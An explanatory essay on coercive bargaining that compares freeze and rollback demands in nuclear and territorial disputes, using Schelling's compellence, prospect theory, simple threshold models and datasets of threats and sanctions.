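# Freeze demands and rollback demands in coercive bargaining

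## What separates a freeze demand from a rollback demand?

In coercive bargaining, one state (the coercer) backs a demand on another (the target) with a threat, such as air strikes, a blockade or a cut in supplies. The coercer hopes the target will give way without the threat being carried out. Three of the best-known cases since 1945 concern Soviet missiles in Cuba, plutonium in North Korea and enriched uranium in Iran. In each, the target had already made progress that the coercer wanted to prevent, and the coercer had to decide how much of it to contest.

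A coercer can demand a freeze or a rollback. In a freeze, the target keeps what it has but makes no further progress from a stated baseline. In a rollback, the target gives up, destroys or reverses progress it has already made, and normally does not resume it. A freeze looks easier to obtain, but it leaves the target with what started the dispute.

The same choice would arise under an international agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models, though no binding agreement of that kind exists. If a party secretly broke one, the others might not learn of it until the model was finished. They would then have to choose between demanding that the violator delete the model (a rollback) and demanding that it train no more (a freeze).

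### Deterrence and compellence

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling divided coercive threats into two kinds. Deterrent threats are meant to keep a target from doing something it has not yet done. English had no settled word for threats meant to make a target change what it is doing or reverse what it has done, so he proposed "compellence" as the best he could find.

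The difference he cared about most is who has to move first. If one driver parks across another's path, the parked driver only has to sit there, and the other decides whether to collide. But if the second driver wants the parked car gone, he has to drive at it too fast to stop, so that only the parked driver can prevent a collision. A deterring state likewise sets up its threat and waits. A compelling state usually has to start something and keep it going until the target acts, so it must choose a form of pressure that it can itself bear for that long. A huge bomb is a fine deterrent because it never goes off if the threat succeeds, but it is a poor way to make a target move because the target may not believe the threat until the coercer has used the bomb.

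Schelling's example of pressure that the coercer could bear is from June 1945. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and France announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. This was a rollback demand, and the French withdrew without a shot being fired.

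Schelling argues that compellence also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely because the coercer acts only if the target crosses a line, but the target of a compellent threat with no deadline can always put off complying. The coercer has to allow enough time for the target to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, disputes part of this. He found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis, and he treats the value of a deadline as something to test rather than as part of the definition. The two views are closer than they look, because Schelling's argument requires only that delay hurt the target, and a blockade already in place can do that without a deadline.

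Every coercive threat contains a promise, which Schelling called an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target also believes that it will not be shot if it stands still. In deterrence, the coercer confirms the assurance each day that the target stays put and is not attacked. In compellence, the target has to take the assurance on trust, because it cannot know whether the coercer will demand a second mile once it has moved back the first.

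### George's three aims

Schelling's compellence covers a lot of ground, from stopping a convoy to toppling a government. The political scientist Alexander George wanted finer distinctions. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, reserve the term "coercive diplomacy" for defensive threats, made in response to something an adversary has already begun. They call it blackmail when a state uses threats to take something from a victim. Within coercive diplomacy they separate three aims:

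- to persuade the opponent to stop short of its goal;
- to persuade it to undo what it has done;
- to persuade it to change its government.

They expect coercion to get harder as the aims grow more ambitious down the list, partly because the demand affects how much each side cares about the outcome. A target has little reason to resist a small demand. But a coercer puts itself at a disadvantage if it demands more than its own vital interests require and cuts into the target's vital interests.

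A freeze demand corresponds roughly to a demand that the target stop short of its goal, and a rollback demand to a demand that it undo what it has done. The first match is inexact because a target that has already reached its goal, such as building a working bomb, can still be told to make no more. A demand for regime change goes further than both. It matters here mainly because a government that expects the coercer to try to remove it eventually has less reason to concede anything beforehand.

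### Why a freeze falls in between

A freeze demand at first looks like plain deterrence, because the coercer wants certain things not to happen. The coercer can also state it in very few words. Schelling contrasted "Stop where you are", which is simple, with "Go back", which raises the question of how far.

Most freeze demands concern something already in motion. If a reactor is half built, the target has to send the builders home by some date. Schelling wrote that deterring an opponent from continuing what it is already doing has some of the character of a compellent threat, above all in its timing and in who must take the initiative. The coercer may have to begin the pressure instead of holding it in reserve. A freeze demand can still avoid the question of how much is being demanded, provided that the activity is discrete. Overflights either take place or they don't, and the same is true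 of nuclear test explosions. But a demand for no support at all for an insurgency is ambiguous when nobody can say what counts as support, and a ban on "weapons research" has the same problem.

A freeze has to be maintained after the target stops. Schelling thought that when compliance means stopping an activity and not resuming it, the coercer needs a pledge, some kind of hostage, or a threat it can repeat. So a freeze on work in progress tends to begin as compellence and continue as deterrence. The coercer applies pressure until the work stops, then waits and watches in case it resumes. A rollback also requires continued deterrence if the target could rebuild.

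The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both demands within a few days. After a US warning against putting offensive weapons in Cuba failed, President Kennedy sent the navy to quarantine the island. This was in effect a demand to freeze deliveries, and it had much of the ease of deterrence because, once the ships were on station, the Soviet government had to decide whether to run into them. It had about two days to instruct its captains, and it turned freighters around. But as Schelling pointed out, the blockade could not by itself remove the missiles already on the island. For that, Kennedy had to demand a rollback, backed by the prospect of more violent action.

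The two kinds of compliance also looked different to outside observers. Moscow could bear the diplomatic damage from turning back some freighters. But taking the missiles home was a visible act of submission, and Moscow could hardly claim it had been about to remove them anyway.

A freeze demand cannot stop an act that is already finished. Schelling noted that if the forbidden act happens once and cannot be withdrawn, deterrence has failed completely and there is no second chance. A nuclear test is an example, because nobody can take back the explosion or what the engineers learned from it. A completed violation, meaning a breach whose product already exists when the other parties respond, raises a similar difficulty, though the target may be able to destroy the product. In such a case, a freeze can only apply to the next violation.

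### A scale of demands

Actual demands vary more than the two categories of freeze and rollback suggest. The table lists six that recur in nuclear bargaining, ordered roughly by how much the target must give up.

| Demand | What the target must do | What it still has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | Nothing, unless a test is in preparation | Weapons, material, plants, results of past tests |
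| Halt construction | Stop work at the site | The unfinished plant and everything else |
| Cap a stock | Stop producing at the limit, or dilute or export the surplus | The stock up to the cap, and the plant |
| Disable a plant | Remove or damage parts, so that a restart is slow and costly | The building, the staff, the existing stock |
| Dismantle a plant | Take it apart or destroy it | The stock, and the knowledge of how to rebuild |
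| Ship material out | Hand its stock to another state | The knowledge, and any plant still standing |

The upper three are normally freezes and the lower three are rollbacks. Disablement is a mild rollback, because the target keeps the facility but can no longer restart it quickly. Shipping material out comes last because a state can rebuild a plant with its own engineers but cannot get uranium back from abroad without the holder's consent.

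That ordering is debatable. A government with a working enrichment plant can replace exported uranium in time, and it might well prefer a quiet shipment to the public demolition of a plant it has boasted about for years. In George and Simons's argument that larger demands stiffen resistance, the size of a demand is how much the target thinks it stands to lose, which need not match the scale of the technical changes required.

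A state may demand "Do not test" after the target's leaders have approved a test but before they have carried it out. Sechser faced a similar case when building his dataset. In 1950, after Washington had approved crossing into North Korea but before any American troops had done so, China warned the United States not to cross. Sechser did not count the warning as compellent, because nothing material had yet changed. By that rule, a demand to call off a scheduled test is still deterrence, however committed the target's leaders feel.

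A demand to cap a stock is a freeze if the cap is at or above what the target holds. If the cap is lower, the demand is a rollback, because the target must get rid of the difference.

### The baseline problem

The same thing can happen to any freeze, because every freeze has a baseline, the date and level of capability from which further progress is measured.

Suppose an agreement allows a state 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the state installs 3,000. The other parties demand that it "freeze at the agreed limit". This is a rollback, because the state would have to remove 2,000 working machines, two-thirds of its programme. The other parties see it as the most modest request possible because the state already accepted that limit. If they move the baseline to the current 3,000, the demand becomes a real freeze, but the state keeps everything it gained by cheating.

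Delay can turn a freeze demand into a rollback demand. Suppose the coercer demands a freeze at the current 3,000 machines, and the target keeps installing 100 a week while they argue. After ten weeks it has 4,000, so complying with the same demand now means removing 1,000. A target that expects a freeze at whatever level it has reached also has a motive to build faster before the freeze begins.

Parties to real disputes often disagree about the baseline. Sechser recounts a quarrel among scholars over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington saw itself as deterring an attack on Taiwan, while in the Chinese view it was forcing Beijing to accept the division of the country. Sechser takes the material facts at the moment of the threat as the baseline, so that a demand to change them is compellent and a demand to leave them alone is not. This gives scholars consistent categories,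 but the governments in the dispute need not adopt it, and Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, gives a reason to think they often won't. He argues that people judge gains and losses from a subjective reference point, and that a state that has lost territory does not usually reset that point at once. A coercer whose agreed limit the target has just broken may likewise see a return to the limit as no gain, while the target counts the removal of its new machines as a loss.

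Whether a threat counts as coercive diplomacy or blackmail depends largely on whose status quo one starts from, as the war in Ukraine shows. Siebens (2022), in *Is Russia's Invasion a Case of Coercive Diplomacy Gone Wrong?*, argues that NATO governments understood their military help to Ukraine as deterrence, whereas Moscow saw it as a hostile policy already under way that it had to halt and reverse. By George's definitions, he says, Russia attempted blackmail, though Moscow would describe the same threats as coercive diplomacy.

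### Three meanings of "more credible"

People often say that a freeze is a more credible demand than a rollback. They can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the coercer is likelier to carry out its threat. This is threat credibility in the strict sense: the target's estimate of the probability that the coercer will act if refused. Or they may mean that the target is likelier to comply, which depends on a good deal besides. A rough inequality shows the difference. Let *p* be threat credibility, *D* the damage that the coercer threatens, *C* what compliance would cost the target, and *q* the probability, again in the target's eyes, that the coercer will punish it even if it complies. Refusing costs the target *pD* on average, and complying costs it *C* + *qD*. So it should comply when

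*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *D*.

Suppose the damage is 100, threat credibility is 0.5, and the target trusts the coercer completely, so *q* is zero. The target will then accept any demand if it would lose less than 50 by complying. If it would lose 30 from a freeze and 70 from a rollback, it accepts the freeze and refuses the rollback. The threat is equally believable in both cases, and only the target's loss from complying differs. Whether a smaller demand also raises *p* is a separate, harder question.

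The *q* in the formula stands for Schelling's assurances, and a high *q* can undo a strong threat. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) calls this the assurance dilemma, because what a coercer does to make its threat believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. Suppose a military build-up raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 but also convinces the target that an attack is probably coming regardless, which raises *q* from zero to 0.6. The largest loss the target will accept in order to comply falls from 50 to 20. It therefore refuses the freeze it would have accepted before the build-up, even though the threat is more credible.

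Finally, people may mean that compliance is easier to verify. A demand's place on the scale is a poor guide to this. Inspectors can weigh uranium once as it leaves the country, but that doesn't reveal material the target never declared. Schelling thought it reasonably clear how the Americans could monitor a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, but even there he allowed for some dispute at the end over whether the Soviets had left anything behind. A freeze doesn't require inspectors to confirm a removal, but somebody has to keep checking for as long as it lasts.

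Verification affects the threat, since a coercer cannot punish a breach it fails to notice. But a breach can be easy to detect even when the threat to punish it is not credible. Seismometers would pick up a large underground nuclear test within minutes, and the target may still doubt that anyone would go to war over it.

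## Is it easier to make a state stop than to make it undo?

The usual view is that stopping is easier to obtain. In *Nuclear Bargaining*, a study of American efforts to talk three governments out of nuclear weapons, Reardon (2010) assumes, without testing it, that persuading a state to stop an activity is easier than persuading it to surrender a capability permanently.

Logically, any government that would accept a rollback should also accept a freeze, provided that both demands start from the same baseline and the rollback forbids the target to resume. Under those conditions, a rollback requires the target to stop and also to give up what it already has. The open questions are how much harder a rollback is to obtain and whether the difference shows up in the historical record, where coercers have made different demands of different targets, backed by different threats. There are fairly good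 theoretical reasons to expect a big difference, but the statistical evidence is poor, mainly because hardly anyone has collected data with this distinction in mind.

### Losses and forgone gains

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, a loss, measured from a person's reference point, hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money. The median student weighed losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Someone with that weighting turns down a coin toss that pays $200 for heads and costs $100 for tails.

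A government forgoes a gain under a freeze but takes a loss under a rollback. If it owns 1,000 centrifuges and plans to build another 1,000, it should fight harder to keep the machines it has than to build the new ones, even if both sets would be equally useful to it.

The theory also predicts that people will gamble to avoid a certain loss. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble is worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. A rollback demand puts leaders in a similar position. If they comply, they lose the programme for certain, and if they refuse, the sanctions may never come.

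All of this describes individuals, mostly choosing between imaginary sums of money. Nobody has measured how heavily governments weigh losses. Sechser lists loss aversion, humiliation and the fear of further demands among the reasons scholars give for thinking compellence harder than deterrence, but he doesn't estimate the effect of loss aversion. A government's decision comes out of an argument among people with different stakes. Some of them may correct the bias, and others will make it worse, such as the head of an atomic energy agency who would lose his job if the plant closed. Reardon found that officials in South Korea in the 1970s disagreed about whether a plant for extracting plutonium was mainly for saving fuel or for making bombs, so they can't all have seen its loss in the same way. The figure of 2.25 is a good reason to suspect that governments overweight losses, but it would be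 a mistake to use it in a forecast.

### Bargaining power and the option to restart

Even a government that calculated without bias would have reasons to resist a rollback more than a freeze. Weapons programmes and strategic territory affect the next negotiation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that states may fail to agree over such assets because whoever receives them can use them to demand more and cannot commit not to.

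One of his examples is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939, and Sechser also retells it in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hankö, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border in Karelia, all to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Some of the islands were worth little in themselves, but giving them up would have left Finland less able to resist Stalin's later demands, and the Finns refused. The Soviet army invaded that November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

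Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument by showing that bargaining can break down whenever a large, rapid shift in power is coming, because the side gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep behaving as if it were weak. A rollback produces such a shift. A half-finished bomb programme makes other states careful and gives its owner something to trade, and a government that dismantles it loses both benefits. Under a freeze, the government gives up further bargaining power but keeps what it has now. It may not keep that power for long, because a coercer that uses the freeze to improve its bombs or missile defences makes the frozen programme less useful as a bargaining chip.

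A freeze is also easier to end. Reardon notes that the target keeps the facilities and institutions it would need to continue, which gives it a kind of insurance. If the coercer doesn't deliver the promised relief, the target can restart its machines, whereas a target that has destroyed its plant must first rebuild. Iran did this in the early 2000s. *The Right Tool for the Job*, by Petrovics, recounts that Tehran froze its young nuclear programme in 2003 during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed work in 2005 after the talks had failed.

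The coercer dislikes a freeze because the target can easily restart, and may have wanted a rollback for that reason. But restarting gets harder over time. After ten years of a freeze, engineers have retired and equipment has corroded, and the target may have lost much of its programme without ever agreeing to give it up.

### A model of the target's choice

A small model helps to show how these reasons combine. Suppose that the coercer threatens sanctions, and that the target fully trusts it not to impose them if the target complies. The model uses five quantities:

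- *S* is the value to the target of what it already has.
- *G* is the value of the further progress it would make if left alone.
- *C* is the cost of the sanctions to the target.
- *q* is the target's estimate of the probability that the coercer will impose them if refused, which is threat credibility.
- *L* is the extra weight that the target puts on losing something it owns. If *L* is 1, it treats losses and forgone gains alike.

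(In the rougher inequality given earlier, *p* stood for threat credibility and *C* for the cost of complying. Here *q* and *C* have the meanings in the list.)

A target that refuses a freeze keeps *S*, gains *G*, and pays *qC* on average in sanctions. If it accepts, it keeps *S* and forgoes *G*. So it should accept a freeze when

*qC* > *G*.

A target that accepts a rollback with no resumption forgoes *G* and also loses *S*, which it weights by *L*. It should accept when

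*qC* > *G* + *LS*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *S* = 30, *G* = 40 and *C* = 100. The target accepts a freeze if it thinks sanctions are more than 40% likely. With *L* at 1, it accepts a rollback only if it thinks they are more than 70% likely. With *L* at 2, the threshold is 100%, so threatening these sanctions will not get a rollback even if the target is certain they will follow. With *L* at Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, the threshold would be 107.5%.

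How much easier the freeze is depends on how far the programme has got. In the table, *S* and *G* always add up to 70 and the sanctions always cost 100.

| Stage of the programme | *S* | *G* | *q* needed for a freeze | *q* needed for a rollback, *L* = 1 | *q* needed for a rollback, *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely begun | 5 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| About halfway | 30 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
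| Nearly finished | 60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

When the programme has barely begun, the target has so little to surrender that the coercer might as well demand a rollback. A freeze is very easy to get once the programme is nearly finished, but the coercer then gains almost nothing by it, so the ease of getting a freeze is a poor measure of its worth.

Libya fits the top row of the table. By Reardon's account, Libya had decided it wanted nuclear weapons but was still very far from producing enough material for a weapon when it gave up its entire programme to the United States and Britain. He attributes this to Washington's willingness to drop its support for regime change and to a long series of exchanges between the governments, rather than to threats. But it must also have helped that Libya was giving up so little.

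The model applies *L* only to the programme, but sanctions are a loss too. If the target feels them that way, *L* belongs on both sides, and the conditions become *qLC* > *G* for a freeze and *qLC* > *G* + *LS* for a rollback. With *L* at 2 and the original numbers, the thresholds are 20% and 50%. Both demands are easier to achieve than with no loss aversion, but the gap between them is still 30 percentage points. So loss aversion puts a rollback out of reach only if the target minds losing its programme more than it minds an equal loss from sanctions.

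That could well be true of some governments. A state that has lived under sanctions for twenty years may regard them as normal, and so see relief as a gain and continued sanctions as no great loss. Leaders may also feel the loss of the programme personally, while the sanctions mostly hurt ordinary people. But this has to be argued for each government, and the laboratory estimate doesn't settle it.

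A coercer can also offer a reward for compliance. If the reward is worth 50, the rollback threshold in the original case with *L* at 2 falls from 100% to 50%. Even if no threat alone could make a state disarm, a threat combined with a reward might.

A rollback can even be easier to obtain than a freeze if the target may resume the activity afterwards. A target that has to hand over its present stock but may then carry on loses only *LS*. With *S* at 30 and *L* at 1, it would comply if it thought sanctions were more than 30% likely, compared with 40% for a freeze. A government with a small stock of enriched uranium and a busy plant might be quite willing to ship out the stock to keep the plant running.

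### What the datasets on threats and sanctions count

To test whether freezes are easier to obtain, researchers would want a list of threats that records whether each coercer asked for a freeze or a rollback. The main collections of threats sort demands in other ways.

Sechser's dataset covers 210 military threats between the end of the First World War and 2001. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. He sorts the demands by subject. Territory came up in 123 episodes, a change of policy in 99, a change of leaders in 23 and reparations in 15, and 73 episodes involved more than one subject. Since accepting weapons inspectors counts as a policy change, demands to halt a nuclear programme and demands to scrap it would presumably both count as policy demands. Many freeze demands would not appear, because Sechser classifies a warning not to test a weapon as deterrence.

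Sechser compares his 41.4% success rate for compellent threats with other scholars' figures for deterrence. Huth found that threats to protect another state from attack worked about 59% of the time, and Danilovic put the figure at 50% for threats between great powers. Both are higher than Sechser's figure, as one would expect if preserving a situation is easier than changing it. Sechser calls this conclusion tentative, because deterrent and compellent threats arise in different circumstances. The comparison is also only loosely related to freezes, since a demand not to invade an ally has little in common with a demand to stop building a reactor.

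Haun's *On Death Ground* (2010) comes closer to measuring the size of the demand. He collected 116 crises from 1918 to 2003 in which a great power confronted a much weaker state. In 77 of them the great power tried to coerce the target into changing something, and it succeeded in 43, or 56%, without outright conquest or major combat. It also tried to deter in ten crises and achieved its aim in eight, but ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Haun sorts core demands into changes of policy, concessions outside the target's homeland, homeland territory and regime change. He argues that a weak state will refuse a demand that threatens its survival if it has the means to resist.

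This rule correctly predicted the outcome in 51 of the 77 cases, or 66%. In nine cases, however, the target had no means of resisting, so the rule predicted compliance however harsh the demand. Haun points out that without this allowance the rule would have been right only 55% of the time. A rival rule, based on whether the target had reason to fear further demands, did worse, with 29 correct out of the 67 cases it could be applied to. These results give limited support to the idea that severe demands meet more resistance, and a demand that threatens a state's survival is much more severe than one that requires it to give something up.

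In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which has the clearest result on the size of demands, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007) judged sanctions a success in 34% of 204 episodes. The success rate was 51% when the goal was a modest change of policy, such as the release of a political prisoner, and about 30% for regime change, for weakening a country's military and for other major changes of policy. It was lowest, at 21%, for disrupting military adventures. Sanctions seem to work better for small demands, but these numbers are weak evidence that freezes are easier to obtain, because a demand to stop a military campaign is largely a demand to halt and can still be very large.

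Scholars have also disagreed about which states count as having complied. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of Hufbauer's book and accepted five. Reardon cites such disputes as one reason he prefers case studies.

Such disagreements particularly affect freezes. Haun scores each outcome against what the great power wanted at the start, so a power that cuts its demands gets no credit for success. After North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, Washington demanded the ship, the crew and an apology. Eleven months later it had recovered only the 82 surviving crewmen, and had itself signed an admission of guilt. Haun reasonably counts this as a partial failure, but the same rule counts against any coercer that first demands a rollback and then settles for a freeze. Haun lists the North Korean nuclear crisis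 that began in 1993 as a partial failure, while Jakobsen's *Coercive Diplomacy* (2007), which records the demand as a freeze, lists it as a temporary success.

### Western threats from 1990 to 2005

Jakobsen looked at 37 occasions between 1990 and 2005 on which Western states used threats, sanctions or limited force against aggression, weapons programmes or terrorism. He separates lasting successes from temporary ones, meaning those in which the target complied and later broke its word. There were only five lasting successes:

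- The Haitian junta stepped down in 1994.
- The Bosnian Serbs and Serbia stopped their attacks and withdrew heavy weapons in 1995.
- Iraq withdrew from Iraqi Kurdistan in 1996.
- Serbia withdrew from Kosovo in 1999.
- Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003.

In all five, the target had to withdraw or give something up. If halts were easier to obtain, one would expect the opposite.

Jakobsen's brief descriptions of each demand allow a rough count, though he doesn't sort his cases by freeze and rollback. Ten of the 37 demands required the target only to stop doing something, such as shelling an airport or obstructing inspectors. The other 27 required it to withdraw, disarm, hand over suspects, sign a peace plan or take some other action, often in addition to stopping something.

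| Demand | Lasting success | Temporary success | Failure | Unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Undo, hand over or take another positive step | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

Excluding unclear and unfinished cases, the target complied at least temporarily with five of eight demands to stop (63%) and ten of 25 demands that went further (40%). This is roughly what the usual view predicts. But none of the five halts lasted, while compliance with the larger demands lasted in half of the ten cases.

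These figures are weak evidence. Three of the five successful halts come from one recurring dispute with Iraq over no-fly zones and UN inspections. Some of the classifications are also arguable. "Stop obstructing inspectors" is worded as a demand to stop, but in practice it means letting them in. And because a halted activity can resume at any time, a halt has more chances to be classed as "temporary" than the removal of a junta does.

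The coercers also did not back the two kinds of demand equally strongly. The three demands to stop that failed outright concerned Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia in 1991 and 1992, and had nothing stronger behind them than sanctions, a no-fly zone and what Jakobsen calls weak military threats. Three of the five lasting successes took bombing or missile strikes, and the one in Haiti took a credible threat of invasion. Jakobsen attributes success mostly to strategy. He argues that a determined opponent will give way only to a credible threat of quick defeat, combined with a deadline, a promise of no further demands and some reward. Western states combined all of these in six of their 21 attempts to stop or reverse aggression, and got at least temporary compliance every time. They never managed this against a weapons programme, because they had no way to destroy one quickly and cheaply.

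### Studies of nuclear reversal

Statistical work on why states abandon nuclear programmes mostly doesn't distinguish between freezing a programme and dismantling it, even though the distinction is obvious in these cases.

Petrovics follows states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. For each year, the study records whether a state's facilities for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium grew, shrank or stayed the same, and which policies other governments applied to it. If the facilities shrank, the year counts as roll-back. This method is good at detecting small changes, but it puts freezes in different categories. Iran's freeze of 2003 counts as roll-back because even a temporary closure reduces the total. A year would count as no change if a state stopped building a new plant because another government told it to, but also if the state ignored every demand and kept its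 existing plants running at full capacity. Since Petrovics codes what the target did and not what the coercer asked for, nobody can use the results to compare the two demands.

In Petrovics's data, states' nuclear facilities shrank in 6.3% of years under nuclear sanctions and 9.1% of years without them. They grew in 16.4% of years with sanctions and 14.4% of years without. After controlling for other policies and the period, Petrovics finds that nuclear sanctions have no statistically significant effect in either direction. Facilities shrank in 12.2% of years with a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement and 5.1% of years without one, and that difference remained after the controls. Both roll-back and growth were more common in years of military clashes, which Petrovics takes to mean that force sometimes destroys a programme and sometimes makes the state redouble its effort.

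Petrovics concludes that coercion is often counterproductive. The figures for sanctions don't support so strong a claim, and the figure for explicit military threats is based on only 26 country-years, with the programme growing in six of them. An obvious alternative explanation is that governments sanction the states that are hardest to persuade and sign energy agreements with those already becoming more willing to comply.

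Reardon distinguishes freezes from rollbacks, and immediate compliance with a particular demand from a lasting decision to give up the bomb. But he studies only three countries: North Korea, South Korea and Libya.

South Korea is the most useful of these cases because the United States got one kind of compliance long before the other. In the 1970s, Washington threatened to withdraw more and more of its cooperation with Seoul, until the whole alliance seemed to be in question. Seoul gave up its deals to buy plants for processing nuclear fuel, but the weapons programme continued in secret at a slower pace and may have revived under President Carter. According to Reardon, it ended only when the Reagan administration offered Chun Doo-hwan's new government acceptance and security guarantees in exchange for restraint. So threats stopped the purchases, which outsiders could see, but did not end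 the effort to build a bomb. Reardon admits that his evidence for the later years is thin.

Mehta (2014), in *Deproliferation Dynamics*, also studies why states give up nuclear weapons. Petrovics groups her work with Reardon's as research comparing rewards in general with punishments in general. The comparison is useful, but it concerns the coercer's tools, and a coercer can use the same sanctions to demand a freeze or a rollback.

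### Coercers choose what to ask for

Even if someone coded each demand in all these cases as a freeze or a rollback, the comparison could mislead, because coercers don't choose their demands at random. Sechser compares coercers to poker players who can see only their own cards. They want as much as they can get without a war, so they ask for less when they believe the target is determined and for more when they think it will give in. Surprisingly, his model implies that threats should succeed more often against targets that the coercer believes are determined, because it has asked them for less.

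A made-up example shows how badly this can distort the record. Imagine 100 timid targets, 90% of which would accept a freeze and 70% a rollback, and 100 stubborn ones, 50% of which would accept a freeze and 10% a rollback. Both kinds of target are more likely to accept a freeze. But if coercers judge their opponents well, and demand rollbacks from the timid and freezes from the stubborn, 70% of rollback demands will succeed and only 50% of freeze demands will. A historian who compared only those rates would wrongly conclude that coercers do better by demanding rollbacks.

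There are signs of something like this in Sechser's dataset. Coercers that spent more than the target on their armed forces succeeded 36% of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60% of the time. States with nuclear weapons succeeded only 18% of the time against states without them. Strength is unlikely to make a threat less frightening. Sechser's model suggests that strong states make riskier demands, but this can't be checked in the dataset because it doesn't measure the size of demands.

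Some coercers want the target to refuse. Haun argues that great powers sometimes make demands they expect the target to reject, to justify a war they already prefer. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 is the standard example. Such demands are large by design, so they distort the record in the other direction, making large demands in general look less effective than they are. Sechser keeps insincere threats in his dataset, on the grounds that their insincerity is often plain only in hindsight.

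The targets are not a random sample either. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has worked mostly on states that depend on the United States, by persuading them not to start a weapons programme. These deterred states never show up as cases of successful coercion. The states that do receive a demand to freeze or dismantle have already started a programme despite the risk of sanctions, so they are more likely to be governments that care little about sanctions or expected to avoid them.

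## Does asking for less make a threat more believable?

A target is more likely to comply with a smaller demand because it has less to give up. But a smaller demand doesn't necessarily make the coercer more likely to act if the target refuses. After a refusal, the coercer has to decide whether the sanctions it threatened are still worth imposing, and a target that expects it to decide against them can ignore the threat.

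### When a refused threat is worth carrying out

Let *K* be what the sanctions would cost the coercer, in lost trade and quarrels with its own exporters. Let *s* be the chance that they eventually make the target comply, and *V* what compliance would be worth to the coercer. Carrying out the threat may also earn the coercer something in reputation, *R*, because other governments will take its next threat more seriously. It should impose the sanctions when

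*sV* + *R* > *K*.

(The small *s* here is unrelated to the capital *S* in the target's model.)

Suppose *K* is 20 and *R* is 5, and the coercer values a freeze at 40 and thinks sanctions have a 50% chance of producing one. Enforcing a freeze demand brings 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 25, which is more than the sanctions' cost of 20. The coercer values a rollback at 70, but sanctions have only a 10% chance of producing it, so enforcing a rollback demand brings 0.1 × 70 + 5 = 12, which is less than that cost. The coercer would therefore not impose sanctions if the target refused a rollback, even though it values a rollback more than a freeze.

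This result depends on how much harder the rollback is to get. If sanctions had a 30% chance of producing a rollback, enforcement would bring 26, slightly more than for the freeze. So a smaller demand makes the threat more believable only if it reduces the target's resistance by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of success. That is plausible when a target would refuse a rollback even if it were certain of sanctions, as in some versions of the target's model. Sanctions are unlikely to change such a target's mind, because it has already taken them into account.

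A freeze can also be too small to be worth enforcing. When the programme is nearly finished, stopping the last stage might be worth only 10 to the coercer. Even with a 90% chance of success, the coercer would gain 14 and lose 20 by enforcing the demand. The target would lose very little by complying, but it has no good reason to expect enforcement if it refuses.

A coercer that cares a lot about its reputation may punish even with little hope of success. With *R* at 15 instead of 5, the rollback threat in the example is worth carrying out, since it brings 22. Some penalties can also succeed without the target giving in. Sechser points out that the American threat to Iraq in 1990 and 1991 failed because Iraq would not leave Kuwait, but that US forces then drove it out after six weeks of combat. If a coercer can take what it demands by force, *s* is the chance that its army wins, and a threat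 behind a large demand may be believable. The argument for asking less is strongest for sanctions, which work only if the target changes its mind.

### Triggers, deadlines and coalitions

A freeze might also make a threat more believable because it ties the penalty to a clear future act, leaves the next move to the target, and gives a coalition a limited aim to agree on.

The penalty for breaking a freeze follows something the target does, such as starting up a new plant, while the penalty for refusing a rollback follows something it fails to do, so a coercer that doesn't want to act can always give it another month. But a freeze has a clear trigger only if the forbidden act is large and easy to see. If a target has agreed to stop at 3,000 centrifuges and installs 20 more, the coercer will hardly impose costly sanctions over those 20, or over the next 20. It has a reason to act only if it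 treats the first small breach as the end of the whole freeze, and the target may doubt that it will. A rollback can also have a clear trigger if the coercer sets a specific deadline, such as demanding that a particular stock of uranium leave the country by 1 March.

A threat is more believable when the target has to make the next move, because the coercer loses nothing unless the target acts. This works for an activity that hasn't begun or has already stopped. If the plant is already running, the target can defy the demand by simply continuing, so the coercer needs a deadline, and the plant keeps producing until then. The coercer could instead impose sanctions at once and promise to lift them when the plant stops. That removes any doubt about whether the coercer will act, but the target may well doubt how long the coercer can keep the sanctions in place.

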